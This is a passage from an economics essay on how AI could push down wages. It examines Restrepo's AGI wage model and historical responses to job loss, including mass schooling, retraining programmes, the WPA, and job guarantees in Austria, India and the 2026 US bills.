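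So the reason computing is scarce matters a great deal. Economists who expect comparative advantage to protect workers are usually thinking of the second row, in which AI has so much valuable work that nobody wants to use it for letters. But competition among chip makers and programmers pushes towards the third and fourth rows.

Employing a person also costs more than the wage. If the server needs 1.2 minutes to hand the clerk her letters and check her replies, that takes $4 worth of server time, and the highest wage an employer would pay her drops from $8 to $4. A commenter on the forum essay suggests that this extra cost could rise as workplaces are rebuilt for AI, just as roads rebuilt for cars left nowhere to tie up a horse.

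Whether the clerk can live on $8 an hour depends on prices, and AI should make many things cheaper. Horse feed got cheaper too, but the costs of stables and farmers' time did not fall as much. For the clerk, the cost that stays high is probably rent. If she needs $12 an hour to live, she is like the horse that was worth $1 a day and cost $1.25 to keep. And if the minimum wage is $10, the company can't legally hire her at $8.

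### Wages when computing can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo extends this reasoning to the whole economy. Restrepo, a Yale economist who developed the model of displacement and reinstatement with Acemoglu, is also on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. He assumes that people have worked out how to do every kind of valuable work with computing, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the amount of computing grows without limit. Computing includes the energy and machinery needed for physical work, so it can substitute for human labor in every valuable task.

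He divides work into two types, bottleneck and supplementary. If the amount of bottleneck work is fixed, the economy can't keep growing unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing food, energy and scientific knowledge. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests that the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

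In the long run, computing does every bottleneck task, even though David Ricardo's nineteenth-century theory of comparative advantage might lead us to expect people and machines to specialise. If AI only designed houses and left people to build them, more computing would produce more designs but no more houses, so it would become worthwhile to move some computing into building. People can keep building alongside the machines, and some supplementary work may be left entirely to them.

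If all work is bottleneck work, output in this economy comes to

*output = A × (Q + c × H)*

where Q is the amount of computing, H is the number of workers, c is the computing needed to replace one worker, and A is the value of what one unit of computing produces. Each worker earns A × c. Take 100 workers, each of whom would need ten units of computing to replace, and let a unit produce $20 a day. Each worker earns $200 a day, however much computing there is.

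| Units of computing | Output per day | Total wages per day | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $2,000,000 | $20,000 | 1% |

*A worked example of Restrepo's formula.*

The economy grows fiftyfold while wages stay the same. People in supplementary work that companies don't automate do no better. They earn less than it would cost to replace them with computing, because otherwise companies would have automated their work.

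It is much less clear how soon the labour share would approach zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations a second, while all the world's computers could do about 10^21, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. On this measure, people still supply nearly all of the world's thinking. But replacing a clerk may take far less computing, because a machine that answers letters doesn't have to imitate a whole brain.

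### Why average wages might still rise

Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. Suppose the average worker produced and earned $200 a day before AGI, and average pay then fell to $150. A firm could hire ten people with the usual mix of skills, have them work without AI, using the old methods, and sell what they made for $2,000 while paying them $1,500. Other firms would copy it and bid for workers until average pay returned to $200. He calls this a "no-AGI zone". Horses could not do the equivalent because they could not set up their own farms.

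The result is about the average. A surgeon's pay could fall by nine tenths while other people's rose. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The old methods work as well for a small group as they did for the whole economy. Ten people can't run a hospital or make a car, so a real zone would need to be large.
- Firms compete for workers and pay them what they add to output.
- Labour and computing are the only scarce inputs.
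- The starting point is an economy with no computing at all.

The horses' experience bears on the third assumption. A working horse needed about three acres of cropland for its feed, and in 1915 American draft animals ate the crops from 93 million acres. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers used the rest of the land to produce food and fibre for people. A zone without tractors would have had to compete for that land. Benzell and Fradkin raise the same problem in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the paper, where they suggest that a powerful AI might use up the wood before people could make anything from it. Seth Benzell nevertheless put the chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI at 70 percent before discussing the paper and 71 percent afterwards.

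Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he argues, the combined income from wages and land would rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of humanity as a whole, but a tenant who owns no land would pay higher rent and get none of the income from it.

Today's workers earn what they do with the help of computers, so a zone that preserved their pay would need computers too. If AGI gave computers more profitable uses, their owners would charge the zone more for them, leaving less for wages.

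In *Discussion*, a response published alongside the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gain to workers "much less assured" if the comparison is with today's partly automated economy. They point out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job, as happened to inventory clerks. They also question the second assumption, because if a few shareholders of AI companies became rich enough to dominate politics, workers might not be paid what they add to output and might depend on transfers instead. Of their objections, this is the most serious for the no-AGI zone, which needs the owners of land and computing to let people leave and work on their own.

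They also doubt the premises. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could hold back growth even with unlimited computing. Some work, such as professional sport, is valuable only because people do it. And computing may not keep getting cheaper. Processors improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. One study they cite found that people would remain cheaper than computer vision for decades at many tasks, even if the cost of automating halved every year.

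Expensive computing would help workers by making them more expensive to replace. But the discussants also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, or about threefold each year. The fourth row of the example's table shows this case, where the software improved and the clerk's wage fell to 80 cents.

Wages could also change abruptly on the way to their new level. Restrepo finds that if a shortage of computing limits automation, total wages rise smoothly as machines take over one task after another. If computing is plentiful and the holdup is working out how to automate each task, pay moves in jumps. People with the last skill that machines lack earn a large premium until somebody automates it, and then their pay drops at once to the cost of the computing that replaces them.

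### What this means for private employers

A private employer won't pay a worker more than the cost of a machine doing the same work plus any extra customers will pay to have a person do it. If AI replaced only cognitive work, this limit would apply to clerks and accountants but not to roofers, because no machine could do a roofer's work. If machines could do every task, the limit would apply to everyone.

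AI that could do every task would also weaken the other ways private employers have absorbed workers. When people wanted more cotton cloth, mills hired more workers. If people wanted more letters answered, a company would buy another server instead of hiring a clerk, and clerks would gain only if the extra demand made computing more expensive. New kinds of work would pay well only until AI could do them. Moving would raise a worker's pay only if machines cost more at the destination, but companies can rent computing from data centres on other continents.

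This need not show up as unemployment. If wages were free to fall, nearly everyone might have a job, but many might not be able to live on the pay. The clerk whose work is worth $8 an hour and who needs $12 could keep her job with a subsidy of $4 an hour, a third of what it would cost to support her if she had no job. The money would have to come from taxpayers or from the owners of the servers.

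## Schooling and retraining: from the high school movement to now

A wage subsidy can help a clerk whose work is worth less than she needs to live on, and so can teaching her a skill that employers will pay more for. Schooling has also helped displaced workers by keeping millions of young people out of the labour market for several years, which leaves more of the existing jobs to everyone else.

The two effects happen together and are easy to confuse, but AI would change them differently. Teaching skills helps only if educated people can still do some tasks better or more cheaply than machines. Keeping people in school delays their search for a job even if they learn nothing an employer wants, as long as someone pays for it. But it only postpones the search, and there may be no more jobs when they leave than when they enrolled.

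### The American high school movement

In 1910, 18 percent of Americans of high school age attended high school, and the number of graduates was 9 percent of the number of 17-year-olds. By 1940 the figures were 71 and 51 percent, according to Goldin and Katz's *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State* (2011). Europe took decades longer. In 1962, only 15 percent of British 17-year-olds were in school, according to *Egalitarianism and the Returns to Education during the Great Transformation of Education*.

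Local taxpayers paid most of the cost of the high schools. The federal government supplied less than 0.5 percent of public school revenue in the 1920s, and in 1932 the country had almost 130,000 school districts, about a fifth of which had a high school. Education Next's *The Human Capital Century*, adapted from a speech by Claudia Goldin, argues that small districts helped high schools spread because neighbours with similar incomes and values could agree to tax themselves for one even where most voters in the state would have refused.

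They had good reason to pay. Offices wanted staff who could type, write correctly and do some mathematics, and factories wanted workers who could follow a manual or a technical drawing. Goldin and Katz found in records from a 1915 state census that each year of high school added more than 12 percent to a young man's earnings, almost double the return in 1955. Farmers gained as much as anyone. Boys who stayed at school may have been more able to begin with, which would exaggerate the return. *Laws, Educational Outcomes, and Returns to Schooling* (2016) avoids this problem by using changes in schooling laws, which kept boys in class regardless of ability. It estimates a return of 6.4 to 7.9 percent per year of schooling for white men born between 1885 and 1912, which is lower but still substantial.

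The schools also changed what they taught. The share of high school students taking Latin fell from half in 1900 to 16 percent in 1934, when 17 percent were learning to type. As graduates became more common, their pay advantage shrank, and wage inequality fell from the late 1910s to the 1950s. Goldin describes a race between education and technology, which education won in the first half of the century. Education fell behind after the 1970s, mainly because schooling grew more slowly, not because technology sped up.

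### Teenagers with nowhere else to go

High schools spread fastest where teenagers had few other options. *How America Graduated from High School* (Goldin 1994) compares Idaho with New Jersey, where factories hired many young people and staying in school meant giving up a factory wage. In 1928, 45 percent of Idaho's young people graduated, compared with 25 percent of New Jersey's, although New Jersey's offices and factories probably offered graduates more.

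Then the Depression eliminated teenagers' jobs, and the industrial states caught up in high school enrolment. Districts could not afford to build enough schools for the new pupils. New schools had taken in more than 80 percent of the growth in city enrolment in the 1920s, but only 42 percent between 1933 and 1937. Existing schools had to squeeze in the rest. These pupils were in school mainly because they had no work, though they also learned something.

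By 1940, high schools were keeping many teenagers out of the labour market who might otherwise have looked for work. The country had nearly ten million people aged 14 to 17. If they had attended high school at the 1910 rate, about five million more of them would not have been enrolled, a number equal to almost a tenth of the labour force at the time. Not all of them would have looked for work, but about eight million people were already unemployed.

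Goldin and Katz compared states that changed their child labour and compulsory schooling laws at different times, and found that the laws explain only 3.4 points of the 50-point rise in enrolment between 1910 and 1938. Every state had a compulsory schooling law by 1918, but the typical law of the 1920s let a 14-year-old leave for a job after six years of school. About half of the laws' effect came from "continuation school" laws, which made young workers more expensive to hire by requiring employers to release them for four to eight hours of lessons a week. Enforcement is hard to measure, but even 3.4 points may be too high, because states may have tightened their laws when attendance was rising anyway. Growing wealth, for which Goldin and Katz use the number of cars per person as a rough measure, could explain 21 points.

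So American families mostly chose high school because they could afford it, it raised earnings, and there were fewer jobs their children could leave school for. It would be much harder for a government to keep teenagers in school when they could get well-paid jobs.

### The GI Bill and China's university places

Congress passed the GI Bill in 1944 because it feared that returning soldiers would bring back mass unemployment. The bill paid veterans' tuition and a monthly living allowance. Nearly eight million used it for education or training, about 2.2 million at colleges, where veterans made up almost half of the students in 1947. Many would have gone to college anyway, but the economists John Bound and Sarah Turner found that the bill and war service together raised the number of men who finished college. Black veterans from the South gained little, partly because segregated colleges had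 few places for them.

The feared mass unemployment never came. Unemployment averaged just under 4 percent from 1946 to 1948 and rose to about 6 percent in the recession of 1949, so most veterans finished their courses when employers were hiring. The GI Bill is good evidence that adults will study if someone pays their living costs, but it hardly tests whether study can make up for a shortage of jobs.

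In the late 1990s and early 2000s, China's state enterprises laid off more than 20 million workers. In 1999 the government raised the yearly intake of universities and colleges by almost half, from about 1.1 million to 1.6 million, and by 2005 the intake was about five million. Supporters of the policy hoped that families would spend their savings on tuition and that school-leavers would stay off the job market for three or four years. Li, Whalley and Xing found in a 2014 study that the expansion had raised unemployment among young graduates.

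For two decades China's economy grew fast enough to hire most new graduates eventually. In 2025 a record 12.2 million people graduated into a slower economy, and that August 18.9 percent of 16-to-24-year-olds who had left education and wanted work could not find it. Students learned useful things in their extra years of study, but expanding higher education did not by itself create the jobs they had trained for.

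### Retraining adults

Workers displaced by machines are usually past school age. The longest American attempt to retrain displaced workers was Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress expanded in 1974 for people who had lost their jobs to imports. It paid for courses that could last more than two years and extended unemployment benefit for people who took them. The programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022.

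The official evaluation, summarised in D'Amico and Schochet (2012), *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, compared participants with similar people who claimed unemployment benefit but could not join TAA. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned either $3,300 less than the others or about the same, depending on the comparison group. Older participants did worse than younger ones. Participants who drew the extended benefit without taking a funded course did worse than those who took one, which suggests that longer benefits alone did not help them. Only 37 percent of trainees found work in the field they had trained for.

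Participants had spent years in courses and then looked for work in the depths of the recession after 2008, whereas many non-participants had found jobs before it. People who join a programme may also differ from those who don't in ways surveys don't record. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) avoids this second problem by using differences between the investigators who decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, so two similar groups could have different chances of getting help depending on who handled their petition.

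Hyman followed about 300,000 workers and found that those who took up the programme gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years. In areas of high unemployment they were also more likely to move away, which few factory workers there did otherwise. But the yearly earnings gain shrank to nothing by the tenth year. Hyman thinks this happened because short vocational courses taught skills that soon went out of date. He found the fading only in states where courses were short.

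American programmes that train people for a particular industry have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four trials that randomly assigned 6,465 applicants to a programme place or a comparison group. One trial, WorkAdvance, tested the same approach at four organisations, which screened applicants, trained them for jobs in fields such as computing or manufacturing, helped them find work, and stayed in touch afterwards. Another tested Project QUEST, in San Antonio, which supported people through one to three years of community college, mostly to become nurses and other health workers. A third tested Year Up, which gives 18-to-24-year-olds six months of classes and a six-month internship.

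| Programme | Compared with | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| TAA, official evaluation | Similar people claiming unemployment benefit | Between $3,300 lower and no different in year 4 |
| TAA, Hyman | Similar groups with a stricter investigator | About $50,000 higher over ten years, with no yearly gain left by the end |
| WorkAdvance | Applicants assigned at random to no place | 14% higher in year 2, 12% higher in year 6 to 7 |
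| Project QUEST | Applicants assigned at random to no place | Slightly lower in years 1 and 2, 21% higher in year 6, 15% higher in year 11 |
| Year Up | Applicants assigned at random to no place | 39% higher in year 2, 34% higher in year 5 |

*From D'Amico and Schochet, Hyman, and Katz and colleagues.*

Social Programs That Work's *Project QUEST* (2024) reports that gains of about $6,000 a year continued into the fourteenth year, for a programme costing about $14,400 a person. However, the trial had only 410 participants in one city, and the gains in the last two years were not statistically significant.

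### Why the results differ so much

TAA and the industry programmes served different people. TAA's participants had often spent many years in well-paid factory jobs, and part of their pay was for knowledge of one firm that no course could replace. Most applicants to the industry programmes had low incomes and no degree, and many had no job, so a job at $15 an hour was a big improvement. These programmes also required applicants to attend interviews, read and do arithmetic at a set level and, in some places, pass a drug test, so those who got in were probably more motivated than most people out of work.

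Results also depended on the jobs the courses led to. The industry programmes asked local employers what they needed and then recommended graduates to them, but one of the four WorkAdvance organisations, which trained people to clean up environmental hazards, produced almost no gain. Per Scholas, in New York, taught computing for 15 weeks at an extra cost of about $4,500 a person, and its trainees earned nearly $29,000 more over five years.

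These programmes raised employment at first, but after a few years the comparison group was about as likely to have a job. The lasting gain came from better-paid jobs. In a strong economy, a trained nurse may fill a vacancy that the hospital could not fill before, but in a weak one she may take a job that someone else would have had. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment by Crépon and others in which help with job-hunting made other job-seekers less likely to find work where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. If AI displaced tens of millions of people, much of the country would resemble the high-unemployment areas in that experiment.

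The most direct evidence on retraining and AI comes from *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), which compares people who took federally funded courses between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who received only job-search help. Among those who had lost jobs that AI can do much of, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022 to 2024. Most of the increase came from moving into work that AI affects less.

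This is encouraging if AI substitutes only for cognitive work, because the less exposed jobs would still exist. But customer service agents, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common trainees, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Most trainees were not accountants or lawyers, and a former cashier may gain from a job that would be a steep pay cut for a lawyer. The period also ended before AI agents were in wide use. If many more people sought the same less exposed jobs, each would probably gain less.

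### What a degree would be worth

A hypothetical school-leaver could earn $40,000 a year in physical work, or $60,000 in an office after a four-year degree with fees of $10,000 a year. The degree costs her $200,000, counting the pay she gives up, and the extra $20,000 a year repays it in ten years. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, pay for physical work rises by 33.6 percent and pay for cognitive work falls by 11.5 percent. The physical job would then pay about $53,400 and the office job about $53,100, so the degree would never repay its cost.

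The example leaves out degrees that lead to hands-on work. Nursing, physiotherapy and dentistry degrees would probably keep a good return as long as robots lagged behind AI, and so would courses for electricians and mechanics. Learning to read, write and do arithmetic would also keep a good return, because nearly every job uses these skills and they make it easier to change trades. Degrees that mainly prepare people to write reports, analyse accounts or program would lose the most, although some graduates would still earn well by checking AI output or holding a legally required licence.

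AI might even shorten schooling if it replaces only cognitive work. Teenagers in New Jersey left school for factory jobs in the 1920s even though high school raised later earnings, and a large rise in construction wages would tempt teenagers to do the same.

Some of this may already be visible. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, unemployment among recent American graduates was about 5.7 percent at the end of 2025, well above the rate for all workers, and more than 40 percent of those in work had jobs that do not usually need a degree. AI cannot be the whole cause, because young people without a degree had even higher unemployment, and graduates had lost their old advantage over the average worker before ChatGPT came out. Stanford researchers found more specific evidence in August 2026, when they again measured a fall in young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to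 AI. Students may be responding. According to the National Student Clearinghouse, American college enrolment grew by about 1 percent in autumn 2025, but certificates and two-year degrees grew faster than bachelor's degrees, and enrolment in computer science fell.

AI may also weaken the education people get at work. In Senate testimony, Justin Heck (*Written Testimony of Justin Heck*, 2026) compares about 13,000 hours of school with about 80,000 hours in a forty-year career, and argues that people learn many of their most valuable skills by doing the hard parts of a job. A customer service agent learns to persuade by dealing with angry callers. If she only supervises software that takes the calls, she keeps her job but may never qualify for the next one. Heck works for a nonprofit that campaigns for employers to hire people without degrees, and he has no measurements yet of how much learning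 has been lost.

The worry seems justified, given the economics of training. Suppose a firm pays a trainee accountant $60,000 for work worth $50,000. The firm accepts the $10,000 annual loss because some trainees stay. If software can do the same work for $5,000, her work is worth only that much to the firm, and training her costs $55,000 a year. Katz and colleagues explain that employers already provide too little general training because trainees may leave for rivals. Schools or governments would have to pay for practice that used to be a by-product of ordinary work. Year Up's internships are one way to provide it, but the program costs about $23,000 more per person than the help its trainees would otherwise have received.

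### Staying at school when machines can do everything

If robots could also do physical work, schooling would raise pay only in jobs where customers or the law insisted on a person, as they might in music, sport and some care work. Most courses in nursing or electrical wiring would no longer raise pay either.

Longer schooling would still keep young people out of the labour market, but it would have to be much longer. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, so keeping all of them in school for one more year would reduce the number of people looking for work by at most four million. That reduction would not grow, because as many people would leave school the year after as before, and the government would have to lengthen schooling again each time machines took more jobs. Losing half of today's cognitive jobs would displace about 50 million people. To take that many out of the labour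 market, schools and colleges would have to keep everyone until about age thirty.

A rich country could pay to keep displaced workers in school even if no jobs followed. American public schools spend about $17,000 a pupil each year. At that price, teaching 50 million people and giving each $20,000 to live on would cost about $1.85 trillion a year, or 6 percent of GDP. But the districts that built the high schools paid for them so that their own children would earn more, and employers gained better staff. Neither benefit would follow if the students were never hired, and taxpayers could reasonably ask why the $17,000 should be spent on lessons when the students might prefer the money.

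One answer is that education has other benefits. Goldin and Katz list several studies that use the old schooling laws to separate the effects of education from the effects of other traits of people who stay in school. Adriana Lleras-Muney found that Americans whom the laws kept in school for more years lived longer, Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti found that they committed fewer crimes, and others found that they were more likely to vote. The health result is the least secure, because a later study of British reforms found almost no effect on lifespan. Some of the benefits also depend on jobs. People with good wages have more to lose by going to prison, so education might prevent less crime if it no longer led to good wages.

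The other answer is that understanding the world, reading well or playing an instrument is worthwhile even if nobody pays for it. Retired people already study for these reasons. The University of the Third Age began in Toulouse in 1973 and has spread to many countries, and in Britain its members teach one another without exams or qualifications. But they have pensions and decades of work behind them, and they chose to come. A 16-year-old who knew that no job would follow might be much harder to teach, since many pupils work mainly for the grades that employers and universities want. Schools would have to rely more on interest in the subject and the company of other pupils, as evening classes and amateur orchestras do. Rich families have long paid for education that their children did not need to earn a living, so at least some people would still want it if they could afford it.

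## Public employment: from the New Deal to the 2026 job guarantee bills

A government can pay displaced workers to work as well as to study. Unlike a private employer, it can hire people even when a machine would do the work more cheaply, as the town council could with its displaced shoemakers, so in principle it could offer everyone a job. In practice, it needs taxpayers or rulers who will keep paying the wages, and work worth organising.

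### The Works Progress Administration

In 1935, when about one American worker in five was unemployed, President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Works Progress Administration (WPA) to give jobs to people on relief. Over eight years it hired about 8.5 million people, and nearly a quarter of American families depended on its wages at some point, according to the agency's *Final Report on the WPA Program* (1946). WPA employment peaked at more than 3.3 million in November 1938, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Job Creation Programs of the Great Depression* (2010). The WPA reached its largest share of the unemployed, almost 40 percent, in late 1936.

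For most of those years at least three quarters of the workers were on construction projects, more than half of them on roads. They built or improved 651,000 miles of road and 125,110 buildings, and installed 24,300 miles of sewers. Most of the others worked in services. Women with little training sewed clothes and cooked school lunches, unemployed clerks did surveys and sorted records, and some artists, musicians and teachers got work similar to their old jobs.

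The WPA chose projects that needed a lot of labour. Employing one person for a month cost about $82, including materials. It cost about $330 at the Public Works Administration, which gave states and cities money to hire private contractors for bigger projects.

WPA workers earned an average of $54.33 a month, when a typical private job in Ohio paid about $102. Congress worried that cheap public labour would drag down private wages, so in 1936 it tied WPA pay to local hourly rates. Monthly pay stayed fixed, so a bricklayer could earn his in far fewer hours than a labourer, and the unequal hours made projects hard to run. In 1939 Congress dropped this rule and required everyone to work 130 hours a month.

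Many unemployed people could not get WPA jobs. A chapter of the final report, reproduced in GG Archives' *The WPA Under the Federal Works Agency*, sets out the rules. The WPA took one person per family, normally the head, and only after a local welfare office had checked that the family was poor enough. Congress barred non-citizens in 1939 and Communists soon afterwards. Local officials also had a lot of discretion. Fishback, Schaller and Taylor (2024), in *Local Administration and Racial Inequality in Federal Program Access*, estimate that about 60 percent of Black male workers, and about three quarters of those in the South, lived in counties where they were less likely to have a relief job than similar white men.

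Limited funding excluded more people than any of these rules. Congress usually set the budget once a year and did not raise it when unemployment climbed again in late 1937, so the share of the unemployed with WPA jobs fell from about 30 percent to less than 20. The programme cost the federal government $10.1 billion over its life, and the states and towns that proposed projects added $2.8 billion. At its peak it cost roughly 3 percent of GDP a year.

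### Did the WPA take workers from private employers?

Employers complained throughout the 1930s that the WPA made it harder to hire. WPA officials investigated, found few workers who had turned down a private job at normal pay, and dismissed those who had. Neumann, Fishback and Kantor (2010), in *The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market*, think the WPA did make hiring harder, even though the officials were right that few workers refused such jobs.

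They collected monthly figures on relief spending, private employment and private earnings in 44 cities from 1933 to 1939. They estimated how each of the three depended on all three in the previous nine months, after removing anything that affected every city at once. They used these estimates to trace what usually happened in the three years after a city's relief spending rose unexpectedly.

Before mid-1935, general relief, which mixed cash and work, was followed by more private hiring. In Cleveland, about nine extra months of relief to a household were associated with one extra month of private work. From 1936, by contrast, each additional month of work for the Works Progress Administration (WPA) was associated with 0.66 fewer months of private work in Cleveland, 0.92 fewer in New York and 1.33 fewer in Los Angeles, and private earnings rose.

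WPA jobs paid about half as much per hour as contractors paid on government building projects, so their attraction was probably security. One worker's advice was to "know a good thing when you got it". A private employer might lay a man off again within weeks, whereas 16 percent of the people on work relief in February 1936 remained on it continuously for the next three years.

The estimates are shaky, though. The Los Angeles figure would mean that putting ten people on the WPA eliminated 13 private jobs, which is hard to believe in a city full of unemployed people whom employers could have hired. In one of the study's statistical tests, past WPA spending did not help to predict private employment. The sample has no southern cities and none with fewer than about 62,000 people. Earlier studies had put the loss anywhere between nothing and half a private job for each relief job. According to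 a Cato Institute article on the New Deal, the economists Kesselman and Savin concluded that few relief workers, if any, would have found other work. They had good reason to think so, since more than 9 percent of the labour force was unemployed in every year from 1931 to 1939, even without counting relief workers as unemployed.

The WPA therefore probably added jobs on balance, but fewer than the number of people it employed. At the Cleveland rate, three million WPA jobs would have meant a net gain of about one million. Two other studies suggest that the WPA's employment figure overstated the gain. Narayan finds in *Large-Scale Public Hiring, Wages, and Community Outcomes* that higher WPA wages drew more people into the programme without reducing unemployment. *Effects of New Deal Spending and the downturns of the 1930s* finds that public works grants helped local labour markets partly recover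 by 1940, while relief grants did slight harm.

Some of the benefits came later or went to other family members. Narayan found that higher WPA wages made teenage boys in WPA households less likely to leave school early. The Civilian Conservation Corps housed young men in camps and paid them to plant trees and fight forest fires. In *Do Youth Employment Programs Work?*, Aizer, Eli and colleagues matched its records to later earnings and death certificates, and found that men who stayed in the Corps longer had longer lives and higher lifetime earnings. In *Large-Scale Public Hiring and Labor Market Outcomes*, Bee and Narayan (2026) compared people the government hired for the 2010 census with similar applicants it turned down. Among those who had only just passed the hiring test, the people hired were about 25 percentage points more likely to be working over the next 15 years, although all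 of that lasting gain went to men. Temporary public work may thus help people whom private employers would otherwise overlook. It is less clear that it would do much for an experienced accountant replaced by software.

### War and demobilisation

American unemployment, counting relief workers as unemployed, fell from 14.6 percent in 1940 to 1.2 percent in 1944. The armed forces grew from under half a million people in mid-1940 to about 12 million in 1945, and civilian employment rose by more than six million as the government ordered ships, aircraft and ammunition. Employers facing labor shortages hired women and Black workers they had previously refused. Shipyards split skilled trades into simpler jobs that newcomers could learn in weeks. The WPA shrank to 271,000 workers in its last year because fewer people needed it.

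Wartime mobilisation was probably the fastest absorption of workers on record, and demobilisation was nearly as fast. More than ten million people left the forces within two years, and unemployment stayed low. Families who had saved heavily during rationing now wanted cars, houses and refrigerators, and factories and builders needed workers to make them. Millions of women also left paid work, some by choice and others because employers gave their jobs to returning men.

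The federal government could do this because the country was at war. Federal spending passed 40 percent of GDP, more than ten times the WPA's share, and the government could conscript people who did not volunteer. Making and using the weapons also took a great deal of labour. A modern emergency that called for software, drones and automated factories would employ far fewer people for the same money.

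### Nordic services and Gulf salaries

The Nordic countries added public jobs gradually and kept them. About one Swedish worker in eight was on a public payroll in 1960, and nearly one in three by the mid-1980s. Most of the new jobs were in nurseries, schools, hospitals and care for old people, and women new to paid work took most of them. Men laid off from textile mills and shipyards took relatively few.

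The American economist Sherwin Rosen pointed out in the 1990s that many Swedish women were now paid to look after one another's children and parents, and he thought the taxes this required were wasteful. But the arrangement also let women take other jobs, and Swedes used the services every day and kept voting for them. Public employers still provide about 30 percent of jobs in Norway and Sweden, compared with about 18 percent across the OECD.

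Sweden had to raise taxes to pay for its growing public workforce, and by 1990 they took about half of national income. When a banking crisis hit soon afterwards, unemployment rose from under 2 percent to more than 8, and public employers cut jobs because tax revenue had fallen. Public employment funded by taxes on wages is hardest to sustain when many people lose their jobs.

Gulf states avoid that problem by paying for public jobs with oil and gas revenue. More than four fifths of employed Kuwaitis work for the state, and the country's constitution commits the state to making work available. Foreigners on much lower pay do most of the private-sector work.

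These countries come closest to full substitution. Other people do most tasks for less money than citizens would, and citizens get their share of the national income through a salary. The arrangement has lasted for decades, although the jobs often involve little work. In 2016 Saudi Arabia's civil service minister said on television that government employees did about an hour of real work a day. The payroll also depends on the oil price. After a price slump, Saudi Arabia cut its employees' allowances in September 2016, then restored them seven months later because the cuts were unpopular.

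The Gulf governments own their oil, so they do not have to tax private owners to get the income from it. Private companies own most advanced AI, so a government that wanted to pay public salaries from AI income would first have to obtain that income from the companies.

### Job guarantees in Marienthal and rural India

Unlike the WPA, a job guarantee promises a job to everyone who wants one, so its spending has to rise automatically with unemployment. One of the best tests of a job guarantee took place in Gramatneusiedl, a small town near Vienna. Researchers had already studied the town's Marienthal district in the early 1930s, after the textile mill where nearly everyone worked had closed. They found that unemployed people read less than before, even though they had more free time and the library had stopped charging for loans.

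In October 2020 Austria's public employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for about a year. Participants prepared for up to eight weeks, then either took a job with a private employer or joined a new social enterprise that did work such as gardening, carpentry and renovation. For the private jobs, the state paid all wage costs for three months and part of them for nine more. People who declined the offer kept their benefits.

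The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the scheme. They put 62 participants into pairs of similar people and drew lots to decide who in each pair started first. For a few months, they could then compare people in the scheme with people still waiting. They also compared the town with a weighted average of similar towns. Participants had higher incomes, more security, more social contact and a clearer structure to their day, and they felt more respected. Their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the town fell steeply and total unemployment fell by slightly less, which suggests that the scheme took few jobs from other people.

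The employment service estimated that a place cost roughly €30,000 a year, about what an unemployed person cost the state. Austrian benefits are generous and last a long time, so a country that gave its unemployed less would save less. The program's small size is a bigger limitation, because a town can easily find useful work for a few dozen people, especially when the rest of the country is paying.

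India has run a far larger programme. A 2005 law entitled every rural household to 100 days of paid manual work a year, such as digging ponds or building village roads, and to an allowance if officials failed to provide work within 15 days. About 50 million households have used it in a typical year, but they got closer to 50 days of work than 100, and wages often arrived late.

Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a reform in the state of Andhra Pradesh that paid workers more reliably. Officials introduced it in randomly chosen areas first. Participating households' earnings rose by 14 percent, and 86 percent of the gain came from work outside the programme, because private employers raised wages and hired more people. This is the opposite of what happened in Cleveland. The researchers argue that landowners had been able to underpay labourers who had no other employer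 nearby, and that when the public job gave labourers an alternative, landowners had to raise wages, which made more people want to work.

In December 2025 the Indian parliament passed a law to replace the 2005 act. It raises the entitlement to 125 days but lets states suspend the work for up to 60 days a year at sowing and harvest. Most states must pay 40 percent of the cost, whereas the central government used to pay nearly all the wages. The central government also sets each state's budget in advance, and a state that needs more has to find the money itself. Critics, including the economist Jean Drèze, who helped draft the original act, argue that this ends the legal right to work. Like the WPA in late 1937, a guarantee with a fixed budget may be unable to hire more people when unemployment rises.

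### The American proposals of 2026

Senator Cory Booker's *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026* would fund a three-year trial in up to 15 places. Representative Bonnie Watson Coleman has introduced a House bill of the same name that differs only in details. A place would qualify if its unemployment rate was at least one and a half times the national rate. Any adult living there when it qualified could have a job, but people who moved in later could not.

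The jobs would come with health insurance like that of federal employees, paid family and sick leave, and up to eight weeks of paid training. Pay would have to match local rates for similar work. The House text also sets a wage floor by reference to a 2023 bill that would have raised the federal minimum wage in steps from $7.25 an hour to $17. Child care, care for old and disabled people, clean energy and infrastructure would have priority. Employers could not use the money to replace existing workers, and private firms that hired people from the programme would get a tax credit. Neither text sets a total budget.

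The bills propose a well-designed experiment and require an evaluation that covers private employment and wages as well as poverty and health. The program is not suited to a national AI shock, because the unemployment rate a town needs to qualify rises with the national rate. If national unemployment reached 12 percent, a town would need 18 percent.

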